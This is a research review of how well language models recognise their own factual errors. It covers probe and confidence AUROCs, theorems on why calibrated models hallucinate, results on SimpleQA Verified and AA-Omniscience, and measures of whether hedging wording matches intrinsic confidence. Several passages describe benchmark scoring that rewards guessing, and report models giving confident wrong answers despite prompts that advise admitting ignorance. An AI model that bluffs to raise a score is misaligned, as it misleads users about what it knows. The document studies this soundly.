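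Meyer and colleagues' results on trivia are a weak counterexample to Yona and colleagues' claim that no method comes near an AUROC of 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. The test had only 99 questions, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight. With nine errors, moving one error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by about 0.11. The models also answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so few of the questions can have been near the edge of their knowledge.

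Agreement among samples did much worse on the same questions, with AUROCs of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. The measure is crude because Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra answers per question. But for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. More samples might have shown some disagreement. If these are honest mistakes, though, no number of samples will distinguish them from right answers.

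A model's AUROC can rise even if its confidence in its wrong answers barely falls. Cacioli found that AUROC rose from 0.57 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 in Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that the older one got wrong with a stated confidence of at least 70. On the rest, its average confidence was less than three points below the older model's. The AUROC rose mainly because most of these confident errors had disappeared.

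### Why probes for known facts score higher

Aijaz and colleagues' probes separated known from unknown facts with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95. This finding does not contradict these results, because the comparison left out the facts a model gets right only some of the time, which cause most of the difficulty. If a model names Ilse Marwede's teacher correctly in three out of eight tries, a probe that reads the model's activations before it answers gives all eight answers the same score.

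Suppose a model gives 300 answers about facts it always gets right, 300 about facts it always gets wrong, and 400 about facts it gets right half the time, and a probe ranks the three groups perfectly. The probe's AUROC is 1 on the two extreme groups but 0.92 on all 1,000 answers, because it can't separate the 200 right answers in the middle group from the 200 wrong ones. Refusing the 300 questions the model always gets wrong loses no right answers and leaves 200 errors among 700 answers. Removing those errors too would mean refusing the whole middle group, which would lose 200 of the 500 right answers, or 40%. The real probes were imperfect even on the extreme groups, so they would do worse.

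### Why calibrated base models make errors

Theoretical work offers a different reason to expect errors. The link between a calibrated base model's errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data goes back to Kalai and Vempala. Their proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each training document states at most one such fact, and always truthfully.
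- The documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution.
- The model generates text without a prompt.
- No missing fact is much more likely than the others, and there are far more possible falsehoods than truths.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They do this by linking the generation of answers to a classification task. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. The model's probabilities can serve as a classifier, which accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that

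error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid answers to each question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers above the threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution. Training a base model to predict text tends to make δ small, just as it tends to make the model's confidence calibrated.

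For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose 20% of questions are about people who never appeared in the training data, and the training text always gives a date. A model that has learned nothing about these people can only give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. Half the statements in the test are true, so the classifier gets 10% of all statements wrong, even if it makes no other mistakes. The model's error rate is therefore at least 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − δ, or about 19.5% minus δ.

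Researchers can use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many new birthday statements will be about people not yet seen in the data. Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, of which 80 million are about people mentioned many times and 20 million are about people mentioned once. The second group's share, 20%, is called the singleton rate. Turing's method therefore estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements drawn in the same way will be about people not yet seen. The rate is a share of statements, not people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears 10,000 times counts 10,000 times in the total.

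With N statements, Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts is the singleton rate minus 2/E, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here it is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated base model, for which δ = 0, must get at least about 18% of the questions wrong. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the much larger correction for sample size would lower the bound to about 8%. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in the larger case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

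### What the theorems do not prove

A model can avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. If the training text gives a date 90% of the time, δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model that never errs. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Developers can also train an assistant to abstain, and how often it does so depends partly on how tests score guesses.

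Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times in the training data, or about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Models make such errors for other reasons, including limited capacity.

The theorems don't rule out a model recognising its own errors. In the birthday example, a model could assign a probability close to 1 to the right date for each person whose birthday it has learned, and 1/365 to each date for everyone else. It would be calibrated and, if forced to give dates, would get at least 18% of them wrong, yet its confidence would separate the right answers from the wrong ones almost perfectly. Kalai and Vempala note that researchers can often identify a model's false statements from its own probabilities or activations, which they consider consistent with their result.

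Yona and colleagues cite the theorem as part of a theoretical limit on how far errors can be eliminated, but they base their case that models can't separate truths from errors on the measured AUROCs. Real models are probably worse at this than the ideal birthday model because they have partial and misleading information. A model that has read about several botanists from Lübeck may give Lübeck a probability of 0.6 for Marwede too, whether or not that answer is right.

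### Do models contain a better signal of truth?

A calibrated model could still get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones if it had information that split a group of answers now sharing the same score. Suppose something in the model's activations divided the 400 answers with a confidence of 52.5% into two groups of 200, one with 95% of its answers right and the other with 10%. Scores of 95% and 10% for these groups would still be calibrated, and they would raise the AUROC over all 1,000 answers from 0.74 to 0.86. Refusing only the 10% group would remove 180 errors and lose only 20 right answers. Researchers disagree about whether models contain such information.

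Orgad and colleagues argue that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer is true, and that earlier studies looked for it in the wrong place. They found the strongest signal at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", while earlier studies had usually probed the end of the response or of the question. On TriviaQA, moving the probe to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for an assistant version of Mistral 7B, and from 0.81 to 0.83 for an assistant version of Llama 3 8B. The best measures based on token probabilities reached 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, so the activations contained some information about truth that those measures did not capture.

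They also drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some kinds of question, such as those where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Together with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a probe can favour a right answer the model never gives, this suggests that a model's usual answers don't use all the information in its activations.

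Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might reduce the downside of abstaining, but doubt that a single representation of truth covers the whole long tail. Results from Orgad and colleagues give this doubt some support. When they trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, its AUROC was usually above 0.5. This overstates the probes' success, because they also counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones. Little of the success remained once they subtracted what token probabilities alone could achieve. They conclude that models have separate signals of truth for different skills.

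*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares the directions in activation space that different probes use to separate true from false, and finds that most pairs are close to perpendicular and that probes transfer only between tasks whose directions align. Its cut-off for "near-orthogonal" is loose, including angles only slightly above 60 degrees, but the transfer failures don't depend on that label. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on more realistic statements than earlier studies had used. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and found that falsehoods in the models' own generated text were still hard to detect.

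Probes have particular trouble with errors that a model repeats. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different patterns among 30 sampled answers to each question. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This may be because a model produces a well-learned falsehood in much the same way as a well-learned truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truth. The probes that Simhi and colleagues tested did better on confident errors, but the models could get those facts right under another prompt.

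A probe for errors on short factual questions may not need a universal signal of truth, however. It has to work only on questions of that kind, and Orgad and colleagues found some transfer between three such datasets. Failure to transfer from trivia to sentiment analysis is weak evidence about whether a probe trained on famous botanists would work on obscure ones. Even so, Orgad and colleagues' best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.85, and at that level a model in Yona and colleagues' simulation still discards about 28% of its right answers. The evidence supports Yona and colleagues' claim that current methods discriminate too poorly to remove most errors without discarding many right answers, but not the stronger conjecture that the models lack the necessary information. A more direct test would be to train a probe on answers about well-known people and measure how well it separates right from wrong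 answers about people like Marwede, including the facts a model gets right only some of the time.

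## Have models come to know more, or to know their limits better?

A model can make fewer errors by getting more answers right or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on short factual questions have come from greater knowledge, and that models have become little better at recognising where their knowledge ends. This claim can be only partly checked against published test results, because the main tests record whether a model answers or abstains and give no credit for expressing doubt where it is warranted.

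### The empty corner

Yona and colleagues illustrate their argument with a plot of 13 models' results from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). This test has 1,000 questions about obscure facts, such as the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Haas and colleagues took them from a larger OpenAI test, SimpleQA, after removing near-duplicates and questions with doubtful answers. Models answer without search tools, which would make the test almost trivial. A language model grades each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

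| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.7% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% |

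The plot's horizontal axis shows the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and the vertical axis shows the share of its attempts that are correct. A model that attempts every question has the same value on both axes, so it lies on the diagonal. Eight of the 13 models declined fewer than 6% of the questions and lie close to that line. Claude Opus 4, which declined almost two-thirds, is far to the left. The top right corner, where a model would answer nearly everything and nearly always be right, is empty. Yona and colleagues attribute the gap to models' inability to tell their errors from their knowledge.

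The empty top left corner is better evidence for Yona and colleagues than the empty top right, because a model needs a lot of knowledge to reach the top right, as well as the ability to recognise its errors. A model that knew only 20% of the answers but recognised all its errors would be at the top left, with 20% of all questions right and 100% of its attempts. No model was right on more than 56% of its attempts, not even those that declined most of the questions.

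Haas and colleagues also made high scores hard to reach. Among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and they finally discarded questions that all the leading models got right. The plot also could not show better hedging, because "I'm not sure, but I think" followed by a wrong name counts as a wrong answer.

Caution seems to have less of a downside in a comparison of two small OpenAI models. GPT-5 Mini gave about 6 percentage points fewer right answers than o4-mini, but 50 points fewer wrong ones. If o4-mini had declined as many questions as GPT-5 Mini, but at random, it would have answered fewer than 10% correctly, compared with GPT-5 Mini's 17%. The two models may differ in how much they know, but GPT-5 Mini probably chose fairly well which questions to decline.

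A plot of results from one date gives only indirect evidence of where gains came from, by including both older and newer models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, right answers rose by 16.5 percentage points and wrong ones fell by 18.9, while the share of questions the model declined to answer rose by only 2.4. Nearly all of that improvement came from knowing more, as Yona and colleagues say.

### Fewer errors, but a higher hallucination rate

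The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has a longer record. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience*. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tool and must reply with only the answer, but they are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second language model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

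The test produces three measures:

- Accuracy: right answers / all questions.
- Net score: 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.
- Hallucination rate: wrong answers / all answers that are not right, including refusals and partly right answers.

A hallucination here is close to a confident error, since the prompt leaves little room for hedging. If a model says it doesn't know but offers two possible names, the grader counts the question as not attempted, even if one of the names is right.

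The hallucination rate can rise while errors fall. The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30/60 = 50% |
| Newer model | 80 | 14 | 6 | 66 | 14/20 = 70% |

The newer model makes fewer than half as many errors. Its rate is higher because it now correctly answers most of the questions it used to decline, so errors make up a larger share of the questions that remain. A model can also have a very low rate while answering very few questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%.

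The net score can also make a model that rarely answers look good. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

### From a net score of 5 to one of 67

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The leading scores have risen quickly since then. The shares of wrong answers and hallucination rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from each model's accuracy and net score. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of wrong answers, which is then used to calculate the hallucination rate. For Claude 4.1 Opus, this gives 31% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of about 49%, close to the 48% in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

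| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Other | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 90% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 50% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
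| December 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Anthropic's models fit Yona and colleagues' claim well. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 31 points and wrong ones fell by 7. The share of "other" responses, mostly refusals, fell from 33% to 9%. Fable 5.1's higher net score therefore came from knowing more. When it didn't know an answer, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong one.

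Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes its high net score mainly to this improvement. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on Google's own test without search was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever declined to answer a question.

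Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no more accurate, scoring 55.25% to Gemini 3 Pro's 55.9% in the March 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. But its net score was twice as high, because it declined to answer many questions that the older model would have got wrong. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 points, close to the 40 points in the table.

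Gemini 3.1 Pro made 44% fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro and lost less than one point of accuracy. A simulation suggests that this loss is unusually small. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, removing 44% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors by abstaining would lower its accuracy by about ten points at an AUROC of 0.71, and by about three at 0.85. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at recognising its errors than most models in earlier studies, or it knows more than Gemini 3 Pro but lost the extra right answers by abstaining. The published scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, it is an improvement by Yona and colleagues' standard, which is more right answers at a given error rate, or equivalently fewer errors for the same number of right answers.

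OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably knew more than its GPT-5.5 and was also more likely to admit ignorance. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, but its net score was only 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44. Its accuracy was at most about 65%, since it was not among the three most accurate models, so it left at least about 13% of questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5.

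### What the accuracy gains measure

Small differences in these scores mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's net score was 13 in November 2025 and 16 the following March. In August, Artificial Analysis also changed the models that grade the answers, and it reports slightly higher scores across the tests it updated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But the leading net score rose from 5 to 44 within version 1 of the test, far more than such changes could explain.

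Training on the test's questions also seems unlikely to explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of them, and across 86 models the average net score was almost the same on public and private questions. More recent training data seems an unlikely explanation too, because fewer than 2% of the original questions were about facts that first became public in 2025.

A model can also become more accurate without storing more facts. In the March results, GPT-5 got 28% of questions right with minimal reasoning and 41% with high reasoning. Both settings use the same model, so the 13 extra points came from better use of what its parameters already contained. Some of the rise in accuracy since 2024 must come from reasoning, which most leading models now do before they answer.

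### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that were too easy to tell strong models apart, so most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. The December leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Fable 5.1 had scored 43 in September, on the old version. Because the change usually lowers scores, Fable 5.2's higher score is probably a real improvement, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

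The Fable 5.2 figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It gave no correct answer to 21% of them, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't know an answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, despite the prompt's advice to admit ignorance.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in December, both at 4%. A low rate is much more impressive in a model that knows a lot. Neither model is among the top three for net score, where third place is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above 64 if it answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, so the accuracy of both models must be lower than that.

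The further these models' accuracy falls below 66%, the worse they would be at recognising their errors. Suppose a model could get 70% of the questions right if it attempted them all, but abstains on enough of them to bring its hallucination rate down to 4%. With the same bell curves, its accuracy would be about 37% if its AUROC were 0.85, and about 55% if it were 0.95. An accuracy near 37% would suggest that Google had made an ordinary model very cautious, while 55% or more would be strong evidence that models can pick out their own errors.

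### Is the corner filling?

On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 is close to the corner that Yona and colleagues found empty. It gets 79% of all questions right and, leaving aside partly right answers, about 87% of those it attempts. The equivalent figures for Claude 4.1 Opus on the original version were 36% and 54%. Jackson and colleagues used different questions from those in *SimpleQA Verified*, but they also chose them to be hard for leading models.

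Fable 5.2's attempts are accurate mostly because it knows the answers. It answers 79% of all questions correctly, and abstaining raises the accuracy of its attempts only about eight points above that. For Claude 4.1 Opus, abstaining adds about 18 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro is higher on the plot than Gemini 3 Pro but no further to the right, as happens when a model gets better at declining questions it would get wrong. About 71% of its attempts were correct, compared with 58% for Gemini 3 Pro.

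Yona and colleagues' claim that most gains came from knowledge therefore still holds overall. It holds for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5, Anthropic's up to at least Fable 5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro. But it was already out of date for Google's newest model when they published in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results have since weakened it further. Their plot used results from September 2025, before these models existed.

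Fable 5.2 does not refute the conjecture that models may be unable to separate truths from errors, since a model can approach the corner by learning more without recognising its errors any better. The Gemini models are better evidence against it, but a model can abstain more often without getting better at judging when to abstain. The developers could settle the question by publishing the share of right answers each model loses at several error rates.

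### Why most tests reward guessing

The way tests score models may partly explain why so few abstained more usefully before 2026, if they could have done so all along. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Even a model that gives Ilse Marwede a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Two models with the same knowledge will therefore get different scores if only one of them guesses, and developers who train for higher scores will tend to favour the one that guesses.

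Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains falsehoods. The researchers therefore think that adding new hallucination tests will not help much while the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

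They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If t is the confidence a model should have before answering, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a right answer earns one, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t.

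Suppose a model is 70% sure that Marwede was born in Lübeck, and its confidence is calibrated. If a wrong answer costs one point, the threshold is 50% and the model can expect to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points by answering. If it costs three points, the threshold is 75%, and the model can expect to lose 0.2 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. (Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as two points, but their formula gives three.)

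The size of the penalty can change which model looks best. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical, more cautious model that gets 50% of questions right and 2% wrong, giving it a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score of Claude Fable 5.2 | Score of the cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 44 |
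| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

This comparison is unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have abstained more if the prompt had stated that a wrong answer would lose nine points. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, and researchers could check whether it does so by running the same questions with several penalties. The net score in *AA-Omniscience* deducts one point for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%, but the prompt states only that a wrong answer is worse than admitting ignorance, not how much worse.

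*SimpleQA Verified* does less to discourage guessing. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. This equals twice the number of right answers divided by the total number of questions and attempts. One more attempt raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score. Claude Opus 4, with an F1 of 28.3%, could therefore have raised its score by answering any question on which it was more than about 14% sure. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F1, 28.2%, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

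Incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis now includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A developer that wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to train its models to abstain.

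For the strongest models, however, combining the two measures rewards admitting ignorance slightly more than learning the answer. On 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong and leaves 9 unanswered or partly answered, which contributes about 10.04 points to its index. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and the contribution would fall to 10.00. If it instead learned the answer to a question it gets wrong, the contribution would rise to 10.25, but declining that question would raise it to 10.28.

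## Do a model's words match its confidence?

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a score for whether a model's wording reflects its uncertainty, which a test that gives no credit for hedging can't measure. The score compares how decisive each claim in a response sounds with how consistently the model makes that claim, regardless of whether the claim is true.

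### Scoring a response claim by claim

Suppose someone asks a model about Ilse Marwede, and it replies: "Ilse Marwede was a botanist. She was probably born in Lübeck, and she published her first book in 1871." A second language model, acting as a judge, splits this into three claims and rates how decisive each sounds, from 0 to 1. The researchers then draw 20 more responses to the same question, and the judge counts how many contradict each claim. The model's intrinsic confidence in a claim is the share of those 20 responses that don't contradict it.

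| Claim | Decisiveness | Samples that contradict it | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| She was (probably) born in Lübeck | 0.7 | 8 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Her first book appeared in 1871 | 1.0 | 13 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The average gap is 0.25, and the faithfulness of the response is one minus that, or 0.75. For a response with N claims,

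faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

A response scores 1 if every claim expresses exactly as much confidence as the samples justify. Needless doubt lowers the score as much as unwarranted certainty does. The average can also hide a bad claim. In this example, the model states a date as fact even though most of its own samples contradict it.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva applied the measure to short answers with a single claim. In longer responses, some samples may not mention Marwede's book. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts such a sample as half a contradiction, so that leaving the book out doesn't count as agreement.

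Rating decisiveness is the least reliable step. The judge learns the scale from examples, one of which gives 0.689 to a sentence containing "probably". Researchers then compare its ratings with surveys of how people interpret such phrases. Yona, Aharoni and Geva found general agreement, but when *MetaFaith* tested the same set-up on 300 short answers, the judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's. *MetaFaith*'s own judge reached 0.67. A newer judge, tested in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), reached 0.88 on short answers and 0.63 on longer texts. Errors of this size hardly matter if a model never hedges, but they make it hard to compare models that hedge in different ways.

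### What an uninformative model scores

A plain average of these scores favours models that are usually confident. If a model always sounds certain, each gap is one minus its confidence, so its average score equals its average confidence. A model that never hedges would score 0.88 if its confidence were 0.95 in 900 answers and 0.25 in another 100.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They average the scores within each bin, then average the ten results to get what they call conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next, and so on up to 0.95 in the highest, for an average of 0.5. A model that chose at random between complete certainty and complete doubt would also score 0.5.

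Other uninformative models can score above 0.5, however. If a model said every time that its answer had an even chance of being right, the gap between its words and its confidence would range from 0.45 in the outermost bins to 0.05 in the middle ones. The average gap would be 0.25 and the cMFG 0.75, although its words would be the same whether its confidence was high or low. A score below 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence. Researchers also need to check whether hedging increases as confidence falls.

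### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five Google and OpenAI models on two sets of factual questions. Given an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, the highest average confidence of any model was about 0.8. Even that model stated answers without hedging when, on average, about a fifth of its samples contradicted them.

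Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped unevenly. Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA rose from 0.54 to 0.70, then fell to 0.53 when the researchers added examples of good hedging. The researchers wrote separate examples for each model, and GPT-4's raised its score from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence, because the models hedged some answers they strongly favoured and stated doubtful ones plainly.

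In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and revised cMFG, which they argued can underrate models that are never very unsure. If a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1, six of the ten bins are empty. If researchers fill these with 0.5, a model whose wording matches its confidence perfectly can score only 0.70. The revised measure, cMFG*, sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups of equal size, and weights each group's average score by the width of its confidence range. The same model then scores 1.

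| Model | cMFG, ten question sets | cMFG*, ten question sets | cMFG*, PopQA | cMFG*, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The models achieved these scores with help from a prompt that told them they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty and asked them to hedge precisely. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum, so the scores may not describe the models as people usually use them. All three models now have successors. The ten question sets include mathematics and multiple choice. On the two sets of mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 did about as well as a model that always sounded certain even though its confidence covered the full range.

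The revised measure is also biased, because it can give a high score to a model that always sounds certain if the model's confidence is high. Suppose such a model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Its cMFG is 0.58 if researchers fill the empty bins with 0.5, but its cMFG* is about 0.90. Part of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores, 0.54 and 0.70, may therefore come from high confidence instead of well-chosen words. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained small open-weight models to score above 0.8, so low scores aren't inevitable.

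### Do models use hedges consistently?

The judge interprets hedges as a typical person would, but a model might use "perhaps" in its own way, for answers it strongly favours. The word would still be informative if the model always used it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 question sets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across the sentences where it used that phrase. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the phrase would have a value of 0.7. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase, and left out phrases that a model used fewer than ten times.

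The phrases kept roughly the same values as long as the type of question didn't change. On new questions from the same set, a phrase's value predicted the model's confidence with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On questions from other sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's trivia answers could therefore be badly misled by the same word in a science answer.

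Different phrases also had similar values. Liu and Cohan measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the values by their average. The result for GPT-5 was 0.16, so if its phrases averaged 0.8, a typical phrase would be about 0.13 away from that average. The result for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.08. Larger models used phrases more consistently across question sets, but the values of their different phrases were closer together.

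Liu and Cohan argue that the phrases didn't have similar values because the models were equally confident in everything, since confidence ranged from about 0 to 1 on most question sets. But a few unusual answers can produce a range that wide even if a model is very confident in nearly all the others. In that case, the phrases would have similar values partly because there was little doubt to express.

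Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one question set to another, but most of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, which fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they choose.

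When Liu and Cohan retested four models with a prompt that emphasised self-awareness, the models' hedging phrases became more alike in value. The measure of spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt can therefore make a model sound more suitably cautious on average without making its individual hedges more informative.

### Hesitant words in reasoning models

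Models that reason before they answer often write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which might suggest they are better at expressing doubt. Gani and colleagues tested seven models on reasoning problems, including mathematics, science and law. They scored how confident the wording of each reasoning step was, and compared this with three estimates of the model's confidence in that step. The first estimate combines token probabilities with the model's activations, and the second uses only how concentrated the token probabilities are. For the third, the researchers kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

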